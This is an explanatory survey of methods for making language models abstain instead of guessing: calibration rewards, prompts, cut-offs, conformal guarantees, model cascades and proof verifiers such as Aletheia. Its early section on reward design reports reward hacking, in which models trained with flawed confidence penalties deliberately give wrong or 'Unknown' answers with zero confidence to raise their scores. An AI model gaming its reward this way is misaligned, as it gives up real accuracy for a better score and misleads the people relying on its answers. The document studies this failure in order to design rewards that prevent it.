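A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers suits users who would apply the same penalty. To suit other users, training can vary the penalty and state it in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this by giving each training question a random threshold. The model's tendency to decline hardly depended on the threshold, and it declined too often even when the threshold was 0. This may be partly because they trained with GRPO, which gives the same advantages at every penalty when a group contains only wrong and empty replies.

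They then had the model answer every question and state its confidence, *q*. A program could compare *q* with any threshold afterwards. To find a suitable reward, they averaged the score that this program would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is the reward for correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²;
- a wrong answer earns −*q*².

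If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so honest reporting gives the highest reward, *p*². This reward grows with *p*, so a model that reports honestly also gains by answering more accurately.

Without the reward for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence in it. Under the squared error alone, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

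Even with a reward for correctness, a model can score higher with a surely wrong answer than with one that has an even chance of being right, if the confidence penalty is too large. Suppose a right answer given with confidence *q* earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). This logarithmic penalty also favours honesty, but it has no lower limit. An honest report of 50% earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average, while a surely wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns about ln 1, or 0.

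| Chance of being right | Squared error alone | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wherever a number is negative, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher. In the last column, this applies to every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving the logarithm less weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, because ln *q* falls without limit as *q* approaches 0. The solution is to reduce the weight and also restrict the stated confidence, for example to between 0.5% and 99.5%.

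Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit these flaws. They trained Qwen2.5 (3B) with each reward on several tasks. In one, the researchers removed two documents at random from a set, and the model had to answer questions from the rest. The table gives its accuracy on the easiest and hardest of these questions.

| Reward | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0% | 0% |
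| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| The same with about a fifth of the logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 20.9% |

The results largely match the theory. Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, where the rewards most favor a deliberate error. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which amounts to abstaining. The flawed rewards in effect scored a blank answer 0 and many honest attempts below 0.

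The full logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only a few points on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Even a reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions cut accuracy on the easier problems of the second set from 53% to 33%.

Che and colleagues also recommend having the model answer every question in training and leaving the decision to decline until later. They would give correctness more weight in the reward than squared error. With equal weights, raising the chance of a correct answer to a hopeless question from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 (0.1²) to the average reward. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the gain 0.11. In experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's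 activations and did not test percentages that the model writes itself.

### A small model against GPT-5

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 (4B) on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using a reward equal to correctness minus the squared error of the model's stated confidence. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The comparison models include a version of Qwen3 trained only to be correct and GPT-5, which was only prompted to state its confidence.

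| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained for correctness | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3, trained for correctness and confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.208 |

Training for confidence did not reduce accuracy here, and the small model became better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 was still more useful for most purposes. For users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2, which is 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for the small model. The small model would have needed about 24 more points of accuracy to match GPT-5.

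The improvement in Brier score over the version of Qwen3 trained only for correctness is worth about 36 points of accuracy to the same users. Some of that improvement probably comes from correcting exaggerated confidence percentages, which rescaling would also do. The increase in AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902 is better evidence that the training taught the model something, because rescaling can't produce it.

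### New subjects and new penalties

A model trained to decline trivia questions may learn about its own reliability or only about trivia, and the evidence suggests a mixture of both. TruthRL carried over to school mathematics much better than R-Tuning did. After TruthRL training on factual questions, the model solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems, up from 83.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. It declined only 2.7%, which is reasonable because it could solve most of the problems.

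Wu and colleagues tested the opposite direction, training a model on mathematics and evaluating it on SimpleQA. Training raised the AUROC on these factual questions from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. The final calibration error is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as they note, but both are very poor. The small model got about 6% of the questions right and must have stated an average confidence of roughly 50%. By the formula for evenly spread thresholds, it scores 0.36, while a program that declined every question would score 0.5. The model's improved ability to rank its answers carried over to factual questions, but its confidence percentages would need correcting before use.

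A model can score lower even when it only moves from one set of factual questions to another. *CalibraRL* reports that a Llama model trained on one trivia set scored 9.7 points per 100 questions on a set of Google searches, compared with 14.4 for a model trained on those searches. On questions that require combining several facts, it scored −1.4, compared with 5.1.

When abstention is trained into a model, it generalizes less well to new penalties than to new subjects. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10 stated in the prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, while the rates of models trained separately for those two penalties differed by 34 points. A model trained with a single penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better overall. The changing penalty seems to have acted mostly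 as noise in training.

### What it costs in accuracy

The experiments by Wei, Mohamadi, Jha and their colleagues allow a direct comparison between models that almost never decline and models trained to decline. The last column gives the error penalty above which the models trained to decline score higher.

| Model and task | Right | Wrong | Worth it above *L* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, factual questions with documents | 60% → 57% | 40% → 19% | 0.2 |
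| Qwen2.5, factual questions from memory | 29% → 19% | 71% → 13% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5, MATH, training penalty 1 | 89% → 88% | 11% → 6% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5, MATH, training penalty 10 | 89% → 63% | 11% → 3% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, medical exam questions, reward 0.3 | 61% → 48% | 39% → 10% | 0.4 |
| Granite, mathematics, after random "I don't know" labels | 66% → 35% | 34% → 26% | 3.9 |

All six models lost some accuracy. For four of them, the loss was worth accepting even when a wrong answer was penalized only half as much as a right answer was rewarded. The MATH model trained with a penalty of 10 declined so often that it is the better choice only at penalties above about 3. Granite improved so much at mathematics from practice at solving problems that this gain was worth more than declining at any penalty up to about 4. All the models are small, and larger ones may lose less accuracy.

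### Better answers or better abstention?

Some of the benefit credited to training a model to decline may come from ordinary practice at answering questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by comparing TruthRL with an external filter applied to the original model. They set the filter so that both systems answered the same share of questions, and tested three models on three sets of factual questions.

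When the filter used semantic entropy as its confidence signal, 84.6% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The two were about equally good at choosing what to decline, but TruthRL had a lower selective error (26.9% compared with 31.3%) because its training had also improved its answers.

So they trained the models for accuracy alone and added a filter, this time a probe that reads the model's activations. Selective error fell to 26.0%, slightly lower than TruthRL's. The filter also let them choose how many questions the model answered. Changing TruthRL's reward for an empty answer from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. Jha and colleagues saw far larger shifts on multiple-choice questions, so the reward's effect on coverage is unpredictable.

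Mohamadi and colleagues found some evidence in favor of training a model to decline. On MATH, their models trained with a penalty scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, especially when errors were penalized heavily. Their comparison used the model's written confidence, while Zhang and colleagues got their best results from a probe that reads the model's activations. A developer without access to the activations may therefore still benefit from training the model to decline.

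## Building the option to decline around a model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still build the option to decline into the system around it. The methods range from one extra sentence in a prompt to systems that pass unanswered questions to another model or a person.

### Permission to leave a blank

*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small undated project, tested nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages, with and without an extra sentence permitting them to leave the answer blank if they didn't know. With permission, the models withdrew 17.4% of their wrong answers and 9.5% of their right ones. For a model that gets half its answers right, this improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.55 times the credit for a right one. The effect varied a lot between models. It was largest in Llama-405B and Qwen-72B,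 while the GPT-oss models showed no sign of withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones.

The output format can also prevent a model from leaving an answer blank. If a model is filling in a form from a scanned contract and the end-date field accepts only dates, it has to invent one when the contract has none. Allowing a null value solves this, and the program can then count the nulls and send them for checking. A field for the reason helps distinguish abstentions, such as "illegible", from claims about the contract, such as "no end date". A developer with access to token probabilities can also read the probability of the null value directly, as with an option in a multiple-choice question.

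### Stated rewards: I-CALM

The wording of a prompt strongly affects how a model uses permission to decline. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried several prompts on PopQA, a test with many questions about little-known facts. One prompt only asked the question, and another told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, asks for a confidence number and states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The last column below applies I-CALM's scoring to all three prompts.

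| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Share of answers that are wrong | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| | "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 44.4% | 0.11 |
| | "I don't know" | 70% | 32.5% | 0.36 |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Question only | 96% | 68.3% | −0.34 |
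| | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.40 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 0.21 |

Given the same "I don't know" instruction, Gemini answered 70% of the questions and Llama answered almost none. Llama could answer about a third of them correctly, so its abstention rate is a poor measure of its ability. As in Moon's experiments, the abstention rate was partly an artefact of the prompt.

I-CALM avoids that extreme, but the models didn't act according to the points it announced. Under those points, answering scores better on average than declining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right, and a program that always declined would average 0.4. All three models scored below 0.4 under I-CALM. GPT-5 mini did better with the plain "I don't know" instruction, which mentions no points.

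Extreme rewards and penalties make the mismatch clearer. Using a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should restrict GPT-5 mini to answers that are over 99% likely to be right. The share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. But GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, even though the reward for declining was forty times the reward for a correct answer. Announced rewards can therefore make a model more cautious, but a developer can't use them to set the confidence threshold at which it answers.

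To test whether the models declined the right questions, the researchers made them guess after declining. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A program that ranked the answers by stated confidence and released the same number did slightly better, with 66% and 18%. The paper scores each method by subtracting the share of right answers lost from the share of errors caught, and reports that I-CALM improves on the program by an average of 28.7%. The change is −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, the weakest of the three, so most of the average comes from Llama.

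Each part of the prompt helped GPT-5 mini. Without the request for a confidence number, the model answered only 25% of the questions. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and more of its answers were wrong.

### Choosing a cut-off

A program that applies a cut-off to a confidence signal gives the developer more control than a prompt does. To choose the cut-off, the developer needs questions with known answers, similar to those that users will ask:

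1. Run the model on the questions, recording its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. Sort the answers by confidence, as for a risk-coverage curve, and pick the cut-off with the highest total score at the chosen *L*.
3. Test it on fresh questions, because the best of many cut-offs on one set probably owes something to luck.

Some developers would rather set a target for selective error than choose *L*. With a selective error of 25%, the released answers are 75% likely to be right on average, but the least confident of them may be far less likely to be right, whereas with a threshold of 75%, every released answer should be at least 75% likely to be right.

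A cut-off on an untouched model beats some methods of training a model to decline. Besides TruthRL, Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its rewards during training. The table shows selective error averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, with coverage held equal within each row.

| Training method | Trained to decline | Original model with a semantic-entropy filter | Model trained for accuracy, with a probe |
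|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

Only TruthRL beat the filter on the original model, because its training had also improved its answers. The researchers isolated this effect by splitting the reduction in errors into two parts:

errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − errors withheld.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 40 answers, 32 of them wrong. That leaves 18 errors among 60 answers, or 30%. If training also corrects three of those errors, the error rate falls to 25%, although the filter is no better at choosing what to withhold.

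Training a model for accuracy alone lowered its selective error in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model using the same filter. But this training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who adds a filter to an accuracy-trained model should therefore refit the filter and choose its cut-off again. The experiments covered only short factual questions and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

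### A guarantee on the number of errors

A cut-off that released 5% wrong answers on the labelled questions may release more on new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that a small correction keeps the expected rate at or below a target, *a*. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the rule to language models. With *n* labelled questions, it works like this:

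1. For each cut-off, count *W*, the number of wrong answers it would release.
2. Choose the most permissive cut-off for which (*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most *a*.
3. If no cut-off qualifies, decline every question.

With 1,000 labelled questions and a target of 5%, *W* + 1 can be at most 50.05, so the cut-off can release at most 49 wrong answers. The developer lowers the cut-off until the next step would release a 50th wrong answer.

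The extra 1 stands for the new question, whose result is unknown. Shuffling it in with the labelled questions makes a set of 1,001. If a cut-off releases at most 50 wrong answers from that set, the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The rule counts the new question as a wrong answer, so it allows at most 49 among the labelled questions. If the model in fact answers the new question correctly, the cut-off is stricter than necessary, but a stricter cut-off never releases more wrong answers.

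The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of its confidence signal. A useless signal only makes the system decline more questions. The rule does need enough labelled questions. With 18, even a cut-off that releases no errors gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so the system has to decline everything.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of labelled questions the developer might have collected. With a particular set of 1,000, the true rate can easily be 4.3% or 5.7%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter rules for developers who want high confidence that their own cut-off meets the target.

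They tested the method with Gemini Pro on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, aiming for at most 10% wrong answers. They sampled ten extra answers per question and had the model judge how many matched its main answer. With 3,200 labelled questions, using this match count gave 8.2% wrong answers and 11.7% blanks. Using token probabilities instead gave 8.4% wrong answers but 21.9% blanks.

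### What the guarantee leaves out

The rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose the limit is 5% and the cut-off lets through 49 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If the system answers 700 of those questions, 7% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only 100, 49% are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. A user who sees only the answers would probably misread "at most 5% errors" as a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong.

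The same rule can't be used for selective error, because a stricter cut-off can raise that error, as the dips in a risk-coverage curve show. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases their rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to measures that can rise and fall as the cut-off gets stricter.

Zong and colleagues use a different method to limit selective error. They calculate an upper limit on the true selective error at each of 101 cut-offs, allowing for chance and the number of cut-offs tried. They then choose the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the target, which gives 95% confidence that the target holds. They tested this on GPT-5 mini with I-CALM, using a fifth of PopQA's 14,267 questions as the labelled set. With a 30% target, the system answered 43% of the remaining questions and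 got 24% of those wrong. With a 20% target, it answered only 16%. With a 10% target, no cut-off qualified, so it declined every question. A guarantee on the answers people see therefore requires the system to decline many more questions.

Both guarantees fail when new questions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of the labelled questions are trivia and 10% are medical, and the system gives wrong answers 3% of the time on trivia and 23% of the time on medical questions. The overall rate is 5%. If half of the users' questions are medical, the rate rises to 13%. The developer can correct for this by giving medical questions more weight when choosing the cut-off, but only after finding out how the mix has changed. Even when the mix is right, the 5% is an average over all questions and doesn't measure the rate on medical questions alone.

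### Errors that every sample repeats

Many filters, including the one tested on Gemini Pro, use agreement among samples as their confidence signal. This works well for errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, the chance that ten samples all give it is about one in a thousand. If the model gives it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%, so taking more samples hardly helps.

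Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for separating right answers from other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The poor results follow partly from the definition, which selects errors on which samples agree. It is more worrying that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer of the other errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so agreement checks may miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

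These errors can also make a conformal guarantee useless. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 60 of 1,000 labelled questions. Those answers have the highest possible confidence, so any cut-off that releases any answers releases all 60. A 5% target allows at most 49 wrong answers, so the system must decline every question.

Checking an answer with a different model works better than drawing more samples from the same one. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The researchers therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors, a probe on the first model alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, and combining the two probes raised it to between 0.81 and 0.93.

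### Handing the question to another model

A second model can answer questions that the first one declines. In a *cascade*, a cheap model tries every question, and the system passes the questions with low-confidence answers to a more expensive model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, with first doing this for commercial models. FrugalGPT used a small trained model to score each answer and accepted answers that scored above a cut-off.

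If the cheap model costs *k*₁ per question, the expensive one *k*₂, and the system hands on a share *h* of questions, the average cost is

*k*₁ + *h*·*k*₂.

This is less than the cost of using the expensive model for every question as long as *h* is below 1 − *k*₁/*k*₂. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives OpenAI's July 2026 prices per million tokens as $1 for input and $6 for output with GPT-5.6 Luna, and $5 and $30 with GPT-5.5. A thousand questions with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens each would cost $4 with Luna and $20 with GPT-5.5. A cascade that hands 30% of them on to GPT-5.5 would cost $4 + $6 = $10, and it would save money as long as it handed on fewer than 80%.

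The table combines these prices with invented results for two models. The cheap model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Its filter holds back 300 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the expensive model gets 210 of those 300 questions right.

| System | Cost | Right | Wrong | Empty | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $4 | 700 | 300 | 0 | 400 | −200 |
| Cheap model that declines | $4 | 600 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
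| Cascade | $10 | 810 | 190 | 0 | 620 | 240 |
| Cascade that can decline at the end | $10 | 800 | 140 | 60 | 660 | 380 |
| Expensive model | $20 | 850 | 150 | 0 | 700 | 400 |

At *L* = 3, the cascade without a final option to decline does worse than leaving the 300 questions blank, because the expensive model gets only 70% of them right, below the 75% threshold. The questions that reach the end of a cascade are the hard ones, so an option to decline matters more for the last model than its overall accuracy suggests.

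In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five sets of questions. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons. Passing a question on raises accuracy only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right, but low confidence often marks questions that both would get wrong.

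*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from a model's activations before the model writes anything, so a system can also skip the cheaper model's attempt when it is likely to fail. On a set of mathematics problems, the paper's system matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model missed 17 of them (5.2%). A router, vote or cascade that chooses among these models' answers would get all 17 wrong, however well it chose. It could avoid those errors only by declining to answer.

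A cascade, which tries a cheap model before a larger one, can sometimes decline without using the larger model. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, set two confidence cut-offs for the cheap model. The system releases the answer if confidence is above the upper cut-off and passes the question to the larger model if it is between the two. It declines at once if confidence is below the lower cut-off, because the larger model would probably fail too. Compared with cascades in which only the last model could decline, early abstention reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%.

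### Handing it to a search or a person

When a model returns a null value instead of an answer, the best next step depends on the reason. The system can search for a missing fact, send a hard problem to a stronger model, or ask the user for a missing detail. A null value is therefore more useful with a reason attached, if the reason is right. In mathematics, the system can also try again, using the errors a verifier flagged.

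*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) puts a human expert at the end of the cascade. The system uses confidence to choose between a small and a large model, and a separate measure of uncertainty to decide when to send a question to the expert.

People cost far more than either model. If an expert charges $2 per question, the 60 questions left empty in the example cost $120, twelve times the bill for the whole cascade. The expert may still be worth the fee. Suppose that a wrong answer does $20 of damage and that the expert is always right. Handing over an answer with probability *p* of being right avoids an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $20, which exceeds the $2 fee when *p* is below 90%. If a wrong answer does only $4 of damage, the threshold falls to 50%. At *p* = 95% and $20 of damage, each handover spends $2 to avoid an expected loss of $1, so a filter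 that sends too many good answers to the expert can cost more than the errors it prevents.

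## Mathematics and software: what a reported failure saves

An expert can take days to refute a wrong proof, because the error may be in any step, whereas checking a date takes a minute. Research mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether giving no answer is more useful than guessing.

In an early case from July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans* (2025), the model worked without tools or internet access, under the same time limits as the students. It solved five problems for 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal, and gave no answer to problem 6. The contest doesn't subtract points for errors, so a wrong answer would not have lowered the model's score. Leaving the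 problem blank did spare the graders from checking a false proof, possibly a long one, since some of the model's other proofs ran to five or ten pages.

Alex Wei, one of the model's three developers, described the blank as an early sign of a model knowing what it doesn't know. Noam Brown, another developer, gave a second example in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. A Stanford mathematician had asked Brown to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model, and the earlier models had all returned wrong solutions. The olympiad model also failed to solve the problem, but recognized that it couldn't.

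The model was right to leave both answers blank, but two examples from its own developers aren't enough to establish how well it judges its proofs. That would also require knowing how often it declined problems it could have solved.

### Aletheia's loop

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics agent from February 2026, runs on the Gemini 3 Deep Think model and can return nothing by design. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its work as a loop of generating, verifying and correcting, with web searches to check theorems and references. A language model plays all three roles:

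1. A generator writes a candidate proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. A verifier reads the proof and decides whether it is correct, needs small repairs or has a critical flaw.
3. A reviser makes any small repairs and sends the proof back to the verifier. After a critical flaw, the generator starts again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches its limit. In the second case, it returns no solution.

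In such a loop, a hard problem gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong proofs, and each decision is independent. If the generator submits ten wrong proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real decisions aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a verifier's error rate on single proofs can still understate the error rate of the whole loop.

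In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a final filter. They prompted Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a journal reviewer, analyze the problem independently, then check the finished proof line by line and label it correct, wrong or fixable. The system withheld proofs labeled wrong and repaired those labeled fixable.

### Ten problems from First Proof

They tested Aletheia on ten problems from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose questions from their own research. They had solved each one in roughly five pages or less but had not published the answers. Human experts have to grade the proofs because the same result may have several valid ones.

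Feng and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia, which used different base models. Both versions left the same four problems blank.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

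Version A therefore got four of its six proofs right, and version B got five, one of them disputed. The headline result of six correct proofs counts only the better proof of each problem, which the researchers chose using their own expertise. A user who picked between the two versions at random would get 4.5 correct proofs on average.

For some of the eight blanks, Aletheia reported that it had found no solution. For others, it ran out of time, which isn't strictly abstention. The final filter produced only one blank, by rejecting version B's proof of problem 3. It let through all three proofs that experts later faulted, including one it had first tried to repair. Most of the useful filtering must therefore have happened earlier, inside the loop or through the time limit.

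OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems and published an attempt at every one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five were probably correct. It had first believed that its proof of problem 2 was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The table assumes that exactly five of the proofs were correct.

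| System | Right | Wrong | Empty | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, version A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Aletheia, version B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI's model | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Version B and OpenAI's model solved the same number of problems, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the four blanks. At *L* = 1, OpenAI's model would have needed two more correct proofs to match Version B's score.

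The comparison between OpenAI's model and Aletheia isn't controlled, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to the model and chose the best of several attempts, while nobody intervened in Aletheia's work. OpenAI's five likely successes included problems 4 and 6, which Aletheia left blank, so another model of the time could probably solve at least some of the problems Aletheia didn't answer.

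Feng and colleagues built Aletheia because they suspect that "many practicing researchers would prefer to trade raw problem-solving capability for increased accuracy", given how little time experts have for checking. Their paper includes no survey of researchers and no estimate of how much harm a false proof does them. Some evidence supports their premise that checking is hard. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

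### 700 Erdős problems

An earlier version of Aletheia, from December 2025, produced far more false proofs. Google DeepMind's researchers ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a public catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and experts graded 200 of them. The last column shows those 200 checks divided by the number of results of each kind.

| Result | Number | Checks per result |
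|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 3.2 |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 15.4 |
| Open problem solved autonomously | 4 | 50 |

The last row uses the count in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Some of the other correct solutions were to problems that people had already solved, though the catalogue had not recorded those earlier solutions.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often one that made it trivial. Even a perfect proof verifier would have passed all 63, though only 13 (21%) were useful. The model also had to notice that something was wrong with the question, as with the flawed mathematics problems in *Soohak*.

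Aletheia still saved experts a lot of work by leaving problems blank. If it had returned a proof for all 700 problems, and the extra proofs had all been wrong, experts would have needed about 54 checks for each solution that was correct as intended. With the blanks, they needed about 15. Checking the remaining candidates was worthwhile if a correct solution was worth more than the effort of 15 checks, which is plausible for an important problem but doubtful for a minor one.

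### Base rates

In the First Proof test, 9 of Aletheia's 12 proofs (75%) were right, compared with 6.5% of the graded Erdős solutions. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher rate to improvements in both the model and the software around it. But the problems were also very different, because every First Proof question had a known, short proof, and most of the Erdős problems had none.

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and let *s* be the share of attempts that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the share of passed proofs that are correct, called the verifier's *precision*, is

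0.9*s*/(0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)).

The table applies the formula to 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Precision | Proofs read per correct one, without and with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 2 → 1.1 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 → 2 |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 50 → 6.4 |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row. Its precision falls on harder problems because more of the proofs it checks are wrong. A mathematician who learned on moderately hard problems that an approved proof was 90% likely to be right would trust approved proofs of open problems far too much. But the verifier also saves the most reading on the hardest problems, where it cuts the number of proofs a mathematician has to read for each correct one from 50 to about 6.

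Consider a verifier that passes 90% of correct proofs when only 2% of attempts are correct. For 90% of the proofs it passes to be correct, it can pass only about one wrong proof in 500. A developer would need thousands of proofs graded as wrong to confirm an error rate that low.

A difference in base rates alone could explain Aletheia's apparent improvement. Suppose that it made one attempt per Erdős problem and that its checks passed 90% of the proofs that were correct as intended. Then about 14 of the 700 attempts, or 2%, would have been right, and the checks would have passed about 29% of the wrong ones. If half of the attempts had been right, 76% of the proofs passed by the same checks would have been right, almost the same as the 75% in First Proof. The two results therefore can't be compared directly, though the checks may still have improved, since the real pass rates are unknown and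 12 proofs are very few.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) measured how often verifiers make mistakes on 21 proofs drawn from First Proof and the systems that attempted it. When a language model judged each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The two it missed presented false but unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. Sun's own method, which makes the model expand every step and give a source for each theorem used, rejected all 10 wrong proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these, from problem 7, the model did not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

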